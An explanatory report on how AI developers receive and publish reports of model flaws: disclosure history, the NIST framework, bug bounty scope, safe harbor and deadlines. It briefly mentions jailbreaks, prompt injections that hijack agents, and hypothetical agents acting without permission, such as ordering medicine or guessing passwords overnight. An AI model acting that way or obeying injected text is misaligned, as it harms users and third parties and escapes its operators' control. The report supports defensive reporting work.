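# Public reporting channels and responsible disclosure policies for AI model risks

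## What counts as a flaw, an incident and a disclosure

AI developers use public reporting channels and disclosure policies to learn about faults in their models from outsiders and to pass on what they know. A reporting channel is the form, address or portal through which people outside the responsible team can report a problem. A disclosure policy is the developer's published rules on what outsiders may test and report, how the developer will respond, and when anyone may publish the findings. It may include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith within the rules. AI developers took most of this practice from software security, and some parts suit language models better than others.

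In a hypothetical case, a woman with a cold asks a chatbot whether she can take a full dose of paracetamol on top of a full dose of her cold remedy. The chatbot says yes, but the remedy already contains paracetamol, and the two together would put her well over the daily limit, which can damage the liver. She happens to read the packet, takes nothing, and wonders whom to tell.

### Flaw, vulnerability, incident, near miss

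The chatbot's tendency to give that answer is a *flaw*, a property of an AI system that can cause harm or breach its stated rules, whether or not harm has occurred. What happened to the woman is a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. If she had swallowed the tablets and ended up in hospital, the exchange would have been an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to actual harm or unauthorized action. Unauthorized action matters for systems that can act as well as talk. If the chatbot had used access to her pharmacy account to order more tablets without her permission, that would have been an incident even if she had thrown the parcel away.

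A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property such as confidentiality or access control. The paracetamol case involved no attack, so it doesn't qualify. The chatbot would have a vulnerability if a stranger could make it reveal other users' medical questions by hiding text in a web page.

One flaw can cause thousands of near misses but only a handful of incidents. A developer that counts only incidents will therefore learn about the flaw late, from people it has already hurt.

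The vocabulary is not settled. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and built a new one. They too make "flaw" the broadest term, covering problems with or without malice, whether or not they have caused harm yet. But they define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers use the first word and security people the second. Statutes have their own definitions of an incident. The terms matter for the woman with the cold because three of the four developer-run forms in the survey (Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two) were for vulnerabilities, and she doesn't have one to report.

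### Who needs to know

Reporting is *inbound* when outsiders tell the developer about a flaw or an event, and *outbound* when the developer tells governments, the public or the people affected about one.

When a user reports that a chatbot gave her bad advice about medicine doses, her report matters to more people than she would guess. If a pharmacy chain built its help desk on the same model, its customers are getting the same answer under another brand name. Other developers' models may have the flaw too. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call flaws that recur across systems "transferable" and consider them common. If somebody else followed the advice and was seriously harmed, the law may require the developer to tell a government. The flaw can also endanger people who never used the chatbot, such as a child whose father asked it about doses.

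| Audience | Direction | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Inbound | The exact question and answer, the model version, the route to it (website, app, another company's product), how often the bad answer appears, and whether the reporter has published it or soon will |
| Companies that build on the model | Outbound | Whether their own product has the flaw, and what to change or switch off meanwhile |
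| Developers of other models | Outbound | Enough detail to test their own models |
| Governments | Outbound | What happened, when, and how serious it was |
| Researchers and the general public | Outbound | An account of the failure and the fix that others can learn from |
| People affected | Outbound | What wrong advice they may have had, what to do now, and where to complain |

A developer can do well on one row and badly on the rest. For example, it can run a generous bug bounty (a program that pays for valid reports) but publish nothing, or publish a candid technical account that the people who took the tablets will never read. The word "disclosure" obscures these differences because people use it for both the woman's private message and the developer's public statement.

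Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors or make them public, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. In practice, anyone who finds a transferable flaw has to report it to each company separately, on forms that ask for different information.

### Where coordinated disclosure came from

The disclosure practice that AI developers inherited grew out of a long dispute in software security about when to publish vulnerabilities. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave one side's history of it in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). In his account, people who found a hole in a program in the early years of networked computing quietly told the vendor. After 1988, many told the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University, which checked the report, alerted the vendor, and published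 the details once a fix was available. A vendor could therefore keep a hole secret by not fixing it. Many holes stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them. Frustrated researchers turned to "full disclosure", publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors began fixing holes faster.

A compromise took shape in 2000. In June a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published the RFPolicy, a set of rules for dealing with vendors, which a University of Fribourg timeline describes as the first known attempt to formalize disclosure. In October CERT/CC dropped its old condition and announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (Hernan 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could publish earlier or later if attackers were already using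 the hole, if the threat was unusually serious or trivial, or if the remedy meant changing an established standard. In an accompanying Q&A, CERT/CC explained that researchers who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have to publish to coerce the vendor, and the fixed deadline now put that pressure on vendors instead.

A year later, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, argued against publishing step-by-step exploit instructions. He pointed to five computer worms of the previous year, among them Code Red and Nimda. Each exploited a hole for which such instructions had been published, and some even used the same file names and code as the instructions. He also disputed the claim that publication spurs people to protect themselves, noting that patches had existed for as much as a year before some of the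 worms struck and few users had installed them.

Schneier's reply relies on what he called the window of exposure. If you plot the danger from a vulnerability against time from its discovery, the area under the curve is the total exposure, and the aim is to make that area small. Secrecy may keep the danger low, but without pressure on the vendor it can last for years. Publication increases the danger sharply but, if the vendor responds, reduces it sooner. Schneier judged that publication had helped much more than it hurt over the preceding eight years or so. He wrote that vendors tended to dismiss a vulnerability as theoretical until someone demonstrated it with working code.

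Culp and Schneier gave more similar practical advice than their rhetoric suggests. Both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, and both objected to handing out easy-to-use attack tools. They disagreed mainly about what should happen when a vendor fails to act on a report. Culp described researchers publishing once the patch is complete, which leaves the timing to the vendor. Schneier wanted the researcher to set a date a few weeks away and stick to it. *Coordinated disclosure*, as now practised, means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time or a fix. It can follow either approach, and much of the later argument is about which one a given policy really offers.

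Longpre and colleagues review research showing that outside disclosure has greatly sped up vendors' patches, which supports Schneier on the narrow question of whether disclosure gets security holes fixed. Governments have since written the practice into law. US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

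Many policies still use "responsible disclosure", the older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Microsoft dropped the term in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), citing the endless debate between the two camps. CERT/CC also avoids it, because people disagree about what counts as responsible. Vendors consider it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders say the same of vendors who take too long to produce one.

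### What a language model does to the old assumptions

AI reporting in 2025 looked much like software security before the compromise on disclosure. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), people either emailed a flaw privately to the developer and never heard back, or publicized it on social media. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. They propose building the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago.

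In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods treat it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ enough from ordinary ones to need their own policies. A vendor may see no need for new rules if it can describe the problem in existing terms, such as a way for an attacker to run code on its servers. The paracetamol flaw is hard to describe that way, and it is hard to handle under existing disclosure practice for other reasons too.

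One difficulty is that AI flaws can be hard to reproduce. Piao, Li and Woods note that conventional software follows instructions that people wrote, while an AI system follows probabilistic rules that it learned from data, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in fifty tries on average, and each try is independent. An engineer who repeats the question 20 times has a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.67) and may well close the report. It would take about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer. Yet if ten thousand people ask, about two hundred of them will get it. After a fix, 150 clean answers in a row show only that the rate is probably below 2%. A single screenshot shows little more than that the answer is possible. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about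 a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

Users of hosted models often can't see which version they are talking to, and after the developer changes something, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the original problem.

Then there is the patch. A deadline works by pressing the vendor to ship one, and Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful: once a company learns about a jailbreak, they write, it can usually implement a fix. These claims are compatible if "fix" means different things. A developer can block one technique while the weakness underneath remains, and the next researcher finds a variant. Software security has some unpatchable holes too, and Sinha and colleagues describe how the industry copes: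 it patches the specific exploits it knows about, raises the cost of attack, and layers its defenses. A disclosure policy for a language model needs to make clear which sort of fix ends the waiting period. (Schneier, for all his enthusiasm for publication, made an exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix and whose exploitation would do serious harm. His example was air traffic control.)

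Fixes are easier to distribute for hosted models than they were for software in 2001. The worms Culp described spread because users had not installed patches, whereas a developer that serves a model from its own computers can change it for everybody in an afternoon. If anyone can download a model's weights, the old problem returns because people keep running the copies they have.

The assumption that fits the paracetamol case least well is that there is an attacker. Coordinated disclosure delays publication because publishing a flaw can help someone exploit it. Learning that a chatbot is wrong about cold remedies doesn't help anyone do harm, and each day of delay leaves more people taking its advice, so there is little reason to wait longer than it takes to confirm the report. By contrast, the 2001 arguments apply almost unchanged to a prompt that reliably extracts instructions for a poison.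 A developer therefore needs to know early which kind of flaw it has. The FLARE-AI form opens with yes-or-no questions for this purpose, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

### What the NIST framework asks

The best-known general guidance in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary and applies to organizations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Five numbered items under measure and manage are most relevant to reporting, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each.

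NIST's *Measure* pages cover how an organization learns about problems with its AI systems. Under Measure 3.1, an organization should have the approaches, staff and documentation to regularly identify and track AI risks, including unanticipated and emergent ones, taking into account how the system performs in use. The suggested actions include comparing feedback from users and communities with the organization's own measurements, and measuring how long it takes to respond to errors. Under Measure 3.2, NIST asks organizations to consider other ways of tracking risks that current techniques can't measure well. It suggests bug bounties and ways for people to seek recourse over faulty outputs.

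NIST's Measure 3.3 is the most relevant item to the case of the woman with the cold. It calls for processes that let end users and "impacted communities" report problems and appeal outcomes, and for those processes to be built into the metrics the organization uses to evaluate the system. NIST reasons that the people who build and deploy a system may not be able to see many of its effects. A complaints inbox would fall short if it never influenced an evaluation, even if someone answered every complaint promptly. NIST also suggests measuring how many people give feedback and how many know that they can.

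NIST's *Manage* pages cover outbound reporting. Under Manage 4.3, organizations communicate incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors including affected communities", and they follow and document a process for tracking, responding and recovering. Affected communities are the people who bear a system's effects, including those who never chose to use it. Naming them matters because NIST otherwise uses "AI actors" for those who actively build, deploy or operate a system, which would leave out a child whose father asks the system about doses. The suggested actions include keeping a database of reported errors, near misses, incidents and negative impacts, with the date, number of reports, assessed severity and response for each. Under Manage 4.1, NIST also suggests sharing errors, near misses and attack patterns with incident databases and with organizations that run similar systems.

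Manage 4.3 specifies no deadline, severity threshold or form of notice. One developer could write to every user who asked about paracetamol, another could add a line to its release notes, and both could claim to follow it, so anyone judging a developer by this item has to ask to see the notice.

NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions don't cover incident reporting itself, though the wording on communities could change. A developer that cites these items in its own policy should record which version it used.

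Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted this kind of guidance to general-purpose models. Their AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems and Foundation Models is at Version 1.1, its first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke are among its authors. A separate Berkeley profile followed in February 2026 for AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue sub-goals on their own. Its authors consider guidance centered on the model alone inadequate for the risks of such systems, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

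## Writing the disclosure policy: scope, legal protection and deadlines

A full disclosure policy has clauses on contact, systems covered, eligible flaws, testing, safe harbor, response times, publication and payment. Many AI companies have no policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) looked for the policies of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%).

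They drew the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They then searched the bug bounty platforms, the files where websites publish security contacts, and the companies' own sites. Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% accepted reports without paying. Another 21 gave only a contact address or something similar. 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products anywhere in these documents. The researchers broke every document into standard elements and compared those 48 companies with the rest.

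| Element | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are in scope | 88% | 49% |
| Which flaws don't qualify | 79% | 41% |
| Safe harbor | 67% | 18% |
| Promised response times | 65% | 31% |
| Rules on disclosure | 56% | 50% |

The gap is widest for safe harbor. It probably reflects how well developed the policies are rather than any effect of adding a paragraph about AI. Companies with well-developed policies are more likely to have covered AI as well, and the "other" group includes companies that list only a contact address. Even among the 48, a third promised researchers no legal protection.

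The study's policy data end in August 2025, and large developers' programs have changed considerably since. Google launched a separate reward program for AI flaws that October. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that hosts bug bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Piao, Li and Woods had listed OpenAI among the companies that send AI problems to an unpaid side channel, but in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of some harms that involve no security vulnerability. In May Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure program to new reports and directed everyone to its paid one. As recently as August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

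### Contact and systems covered

The contact clause can be as short as an email address, and Piao, Li and Woods recommend that companies with no channel publish at least that. Longpre and Appel also want people to be able to report anonymously and still take part while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw, and they want the developer to be able to triage reports (check them, judge their severity and assign them to someone) in the same place. Unlike an inbox, which does neither well, a hosted platform does both, but it usually asks people to register, and a user who has just received bad advice about a cold remedy may not bother. A developer that wants to hear from ordinary users as well as researchers therefore needs a way to report without registering.

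Developers that handle security and safety reports separately also have to deal with reports sent to the wrong place. OpenAI's two bounty teams forward misdirected reports to each other. Anthropic has a smaller problem of this kind because its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, and its bug bounty rules, published in May 2026, give different email addresses for jailbreaks. Both inboxes may work, but a reporter can't tell which is current.

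The next clause lists the systems covered. This is easy for websites. Anthropic includes every internet-facing system it owns or controls and excludes those that other companies run, even under Anthropic's own domain. It is harder for models because one company's model often sits inside another company's product. If a pharmacy's AI help desk gives dangerous advice, the cause could be the model or the pharmacy's instructions to it, and the customer may not know whose model it is.

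One option is to redirect the reporter. Microsoft tells researchers in its Copilot bounty rules to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. That works if the reporter can tell where the fault lies. Piao, Li and Woods suggest that companies building on another company's model should either forward relevant reports or disclose which AI services they use and link to the right policy. Forwarding seems the better default, since the company knows its supplier and the customer usually doesn't. Microsoft goes further for ordinary code and will pay for flaws in third-party or open-source software that affect its own products, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*.

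### Which flaws qualify

Most of the disagreement is about this clause. Piao, Li and Woods counted how often the 48 policies that mention AI put a given kind of flaw in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
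| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 48 policies contained only 11 mentions of jailbreaking, so the typical policy left it unclear whether jailbreaks were in scope. The counts are small, but they show a clear enough pattern. Vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security property or threaten their intellectual property, and they often refuse flaws that consist of the model producing bad output.

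Eight vendors objected that such reports demonstrate no security impact, seven said the model is behaving as expected, five said the problem is hard to reproduce, and two said they can't patch it. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

Nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the claim that these flaws can't be patched is partly right, but developers now pay for some of them. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), invited researchers can earn up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions past Anthropic's classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on biological risks. The same companies therefore exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties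 but pay for them through other programs. Anthropic's program seems workable because the company has a classifier it can change and a question set for deciding whether a report counts. An open offer to pay for any jailbreak would have neither, and researchers could sell the same weakness many times in slightly different words.

A developer that can't fix jailbreaks has a decent argument against paying for every one. It still has good reason to read the reports, because it may be able to warn users, restrict a feature or block the worst version of a flaw it can't remove.

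Reproducibility is a problem, so OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection that hijacks someone's AI agent to work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also serious attacks. If an injection works one time in ten and an attacker tries it on ten people, there is about a 65% chance that at least one falls victim. Bad advice that appears once in fifty answers would also fall far below the threshold. A developer could instead weigh a flaw's frequency, which Longpre and Appel want reporters to state, against its harm.

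The argument about the user's own session makes sense in traditional security, where someone who breaks only their own account harms nobody else. Microsoft applies it to prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also makes sense when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing. But it fails when a jailbreak yields usable instructions for a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. It also fails when a chatbot tells a sick person to take the wrong dose, because the person harmed is a user who wasn't trying to attack the system.

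Some vendors also consider whether the output gives users anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI that other tools already made possible, such as producing an answer that anyone can find online. OpenAI has a similar exclusion for information that is easy to find with a search engine. This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, but it has little bearing on false statements, which are a problem because users believe them.

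Critics of these exclusions point to the kinds of incidents that actually occur. Piao, Li and Woods took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked 320 of them to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% and misinformation for 15%, so content problems made up 41% in total. Only 5% of the vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err) accounted for less than 10% of the incidents, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft covered them at length in their policies.

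There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 41% figure. The database draws on news reports and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's false claim about a politician than a security hole that engineers quietly fix. Also, if bug bounties work, the flaws they cover should turn up less often as incidents, so a low count of those flaws might be a sign of success. The figures still show that a developer without a channel for content flaws would not hear about a large class of known failures, though they don't show that content flaws do most of the harm.

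Academic security research has a similar focus to the policies. Of 359 papers on AI security and safety published at four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than half dealt with attacks on the model itself, such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model extraction, as would be expected at security conferences. Vendors also lagged behind researchers, sometimes by years. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and the first vendors to put such attacks in scope, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. In 2020, the software company Asana said it would consider such reports, a year after academics had studied something similar.

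The two camps are closer on the remedy than their argument suggests. Longpre and Appel want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Piao, Li and Woods don't go as far as asking vendors to put content flaws in scope, but they recommend dedicated safety reporting channels and monitoring of trends. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "scope", which can refer to whether the developer will read a report, protect the reporter or pay. A policy can commit the developer to reading reports and protecting reporters for every flaw, while limiting payment to a short list.

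### How outsiders may test

Most testing rules come from server security. Anthropic's bounty rules bar researchers from breaking into other people's accounts, exploiting a vulnerability further than they need to prove it exists, keeping data they collect, or generating substantial traffic. A sensible policy would keep these rules because they protect customers.

Rules against retaining data and generating substantial traffic fit model testing less well than conventional security testing. Researchers have to keep a model's bad answers because the answers themselves are the evidence. Anthropic's ban on retaining data is presumably meant to protect customers' records, but its wording is broader. Measuring how often a rare answer appears can take hundreds of queries, and a cautious researcher might wonder whether that counts as substantial traffic. A policy for models should therefore state how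 many automated queries are acceptable, whether researchers may keep and share outputs, and what they should do with any dangerous material a test produces.

A company's general terms of service can also prohibit research that its disclosure policy allows. Longpre and Appel note that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, covers a lot of ordinary research. GitHub, the code-hosting company, addresses this with a safe harbor that gives researchers a limited exemption when their bounty work violates certain site policies.

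A developer also has to distinguish testers from attackers, since their requests can look identical. Anthropic requires bounty participants to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and to tag their requests with their HackerOne username. Participants in its jailbreak bounty get free access to a version of the model reserved for authorized testing. Both measures make good faith easier to verify, but only for people who signed up before they found anything.

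### Safe harbor

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors from fields including machine learning, law and software security, makes the fullest case for legal protection. It argues that developers' own tests miss flaws that outsiders would find, but that the outsiders' methods may breach the terms of service, so a researcher who reports a flaw can give the company evidence against her. Many researchers therefore, it says, report nothing or tell only one of the developers affected. A public promise not to sue would remove much of that risk, and a company that had no wish to sue would give up little by making it.

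Longpre and Appel propose that a company promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. Researchers would not have to prove their good intentions, because the company would be responsible for finding a violation.

For many researchers, losing an account is a more immediate fear than being sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. According to a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, researchers have lost access at several companies, and some also worry about their chances of being hired there. It's hard to know how many reports this has prevented, since researchers who keep quiet leave no record. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*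 (2025) found no major developer of foundation models that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

HackerOne's guidance gives a useful standard for judging a legal protection clause, although HackerOne has a commercial interest in more firms running disclosure programs. It recommends that protection apply by default to all good-faith research, including work done before the researcher submitted anything or accepted any terms. It also says a firm should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. HackerOne offers one standard text for security research and another for AI research, which covers activities such as probing a model's behavior and bypassing its safeguards. Adopting either text does not change the program's scope.

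Anthropic's clause falls short of this. It promises not to pursue legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it does not mention account bans. Anthropic encourages researchers to report jailbreaks by email, but it gives them no clear promise of protection, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models from the vulnerabilities it covers. Its conditions for presuming good faith also include not living in a country under US sanctions. Sanctions are a more obvious reason not to pay a researcher than to leave her unprotected when she reports a flaw for free.

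A disclosure policy can offer legal protection for research that it doesn't reward. In 2024, OpenAI paid no bounties for most model-related problems and directed reports of them to a separate form, but it still promised safe harbor for research on these problems that followed its policy.

A company's safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so a researcher who tests a pharmacy's chatbot needs permission from both the pharmacy and the model developer. GitHub offers researchers some protection from third parties. It will pass the substance of a report to an affected third party only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action.

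The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. It is much less clear whether testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice counts as security research. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has asked the department to extend the protection to AI research and has supported a similar exemption from copyright restrictions. In the meantime, a policy can go beyond a promise not to sue by stating that the company authorizes research within its rules. This matters because the anti-hacking law is about access without authorization. However, a company can't authorize acts that are illegal regardless of its permission, such as generating sexual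 images of children to test a filter.

These limits are one reason to want more than voluntary promises. According to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, the 34-author paper recommends requiring providers to offer safe harbors.

A safe harbor could also protect people with bad intentions. Someone caught collecting instructions for making a poison could claim to have been doing research. The standard conditions address part of this problem. Anthropic withholds protection from anyone who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure, and HackerOne's definition requires research to be designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve safety. A safe harbor also does not require a developer to switch off its safeguards or answer a dangerous request.

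The remaining question is when protection should start. If it starts only when a report arrives, it excludes people who collect information about poisons and never report it, but it also excludes an honest researcher whose account a filter suspends halfway through her tests. If it covers all good-faith work from the start, the developer has to trust some people's accounts of what they were doing. Registering testers in advance avoids this dilemma but lets the developer choose who may examine it, which is what advocates of safe harbor objected to. A reasonable compromise would be to protect routine testing by default, require registration for the few subjects where a successful test produces something dangerous, and give suspended researchers a quick appeal to a person.

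### Response times and publication

Promised response times in the vendor study ranged from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible". Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same in its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, but that policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

An acknowledgement is the easiest thing to promise because an automatic reply would satisfy it. Reporters also want to know when the developer will decide whether the flaw is real and when it will act on it. The two companies are vaguer about both. Anthropic offers its best efforts to keep people updated and to finish promptly, and OpenAI says it will share noteworthy progress. Some vagueness is fair, since nobody can guarantee a date for a fix that may not exist. A deadline for deciding whether the flaw is real is more realistic, and reporters would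 then know when to treat silence as a refusal.

The publication clause determines who controls the timing. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to reveal nothing until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix and will then agree a timeline with them, also with no outer limit. Both arrangements leave the timing mostly with the vendor, as Culp preferred in 2001. Anthropic is stricter with others. From January 2027, it will generally publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

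The programs that pay the most also have the strictest confidentiality rules. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not reveal any jailbreak outside the program without consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. The risk of biological weapons is a serious argument for this rule, because variants of a jailbreak may still work after the original is blocked. But the agreement also prevents outsiders from checking the fix, and it seems to require consent even to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. In its ordinary bounty rules, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. It could extend that promise to the jailbreak program while still forbidding participants to publish jailbreaks.

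### Payment

According to earlier research that Piao, Li and Woods review, bug bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the same flaws itself. They also attract low-quality reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI.

The Edinburgh researchers found public reward information for AI vulnerabilities in 33 bounties. Twenty used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional one.

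The amounts at stake in AI are still modest. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, about two years after it extended its rewards to them. ITPro put Google's payments for vulnerabilities of all kinds at $11.8 million for a single year. The current offers look like this:

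| Program | What can earn money | What normally can't | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Depends on the flaw |
| Anthropic, invited jailbreak bounty | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | $7,500 |
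| Google, AI program | Security flaws and abuse issues in AI products | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, alignment issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with extras |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws, including moderate ones | Content issues, injections that affect only the attacker | $30,000 |

OpenAI's figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the higher figure for Google from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, and Microsoft's from eWeek. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft invite unpaid reports of content problems.

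OpenAI's program is the most interesting of these for safety because it may pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Dangerous medical advice could meet the first condition. The second is hard for outsiders to meet, since they can't see how the model works and may not know what would fix it.

The scope of these programs also keeps changing. Anthropic's bounty had concentrated on biology. When the company redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model, it opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities and published a draft scale for rating their severity.

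A $35,000 reward will draw skilled people toward biological jailbreaks, which is presumably its purpose, but it won't bring in a report from someone with a cold who happens to notice a wrong dose in a model's answer. That user isn't looking for bounties. They need a form they can find and some sign that a person will read it.

The clearest account of other companies' policies is still the one by Piao, Li and Woods from August 2025. They placed Meta among nine vendors that actively encouraged AI reports, although Meta excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently. Huawei's policy did not mention AI, so anyone who found a flaw in one of its models couldn't tell whether the company wanted a report.

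## Receiving and sorting reports

Many people who report problems with an AI model have never read the developer's disclosure policy, and the evidence they bring varies widely. A researcher usually has a method, a set of prompts and a count of how often they worked. A user may have only a screenshot. An employee may have an internal test result that managers ignored. Some people who report problems have never used the model. For example, an accounting firm might find in its server logs that someone's AI agent tried to guess its passwords overnight. The firm would have times and network addresses but no prompts, and it might not know whose model it was.

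A single security inbox suits the researcher better than the other three. Security staff look for a broken security property, so they may close the woman's report as having no security impact. The accounting firm can't complete a form that requires a model name and a prompt, although its report may be the most urgent because the agent could still be running. The employee has to wonder which of her colleagues reads the inbox.

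Adding more inboxes can create confusion. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting routes. Only 3 of the 12 systems in their survey accepted anonymous reports. A single public form seems better than several inboxes, because the developer can then sort reports among its teams and the reporter doesn't need to tell a safety flaw from a vulnerability.

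Plain email is a poor substitute for a reporting form. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that curl, the open-source data-transfer tool he founded, refuses vulnerability reports by email because his team can't keep track of them and because it is much harder to publish the whole exchange afterwards.

### Staff channels and SB 53

Employees know things that outsiders can't see, such as a failed safety test or a decision to release a model with a known flaw. If they use the public form, they may breach their confidentiality agreements, and the report may reach the manager it concerns. A staff channel therefore needs a recipient outside the product team's chain of command. It should also let employees report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

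California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives some employees of AI developers legal protection. According to CalMatters, it protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. A support worker who has read fifty complaints about paracetamol may not qualify. The complaints are probably outside the law's scope too, since legislators wrote it for catastrophes such as an AI system causing more than $1 billion in damage.

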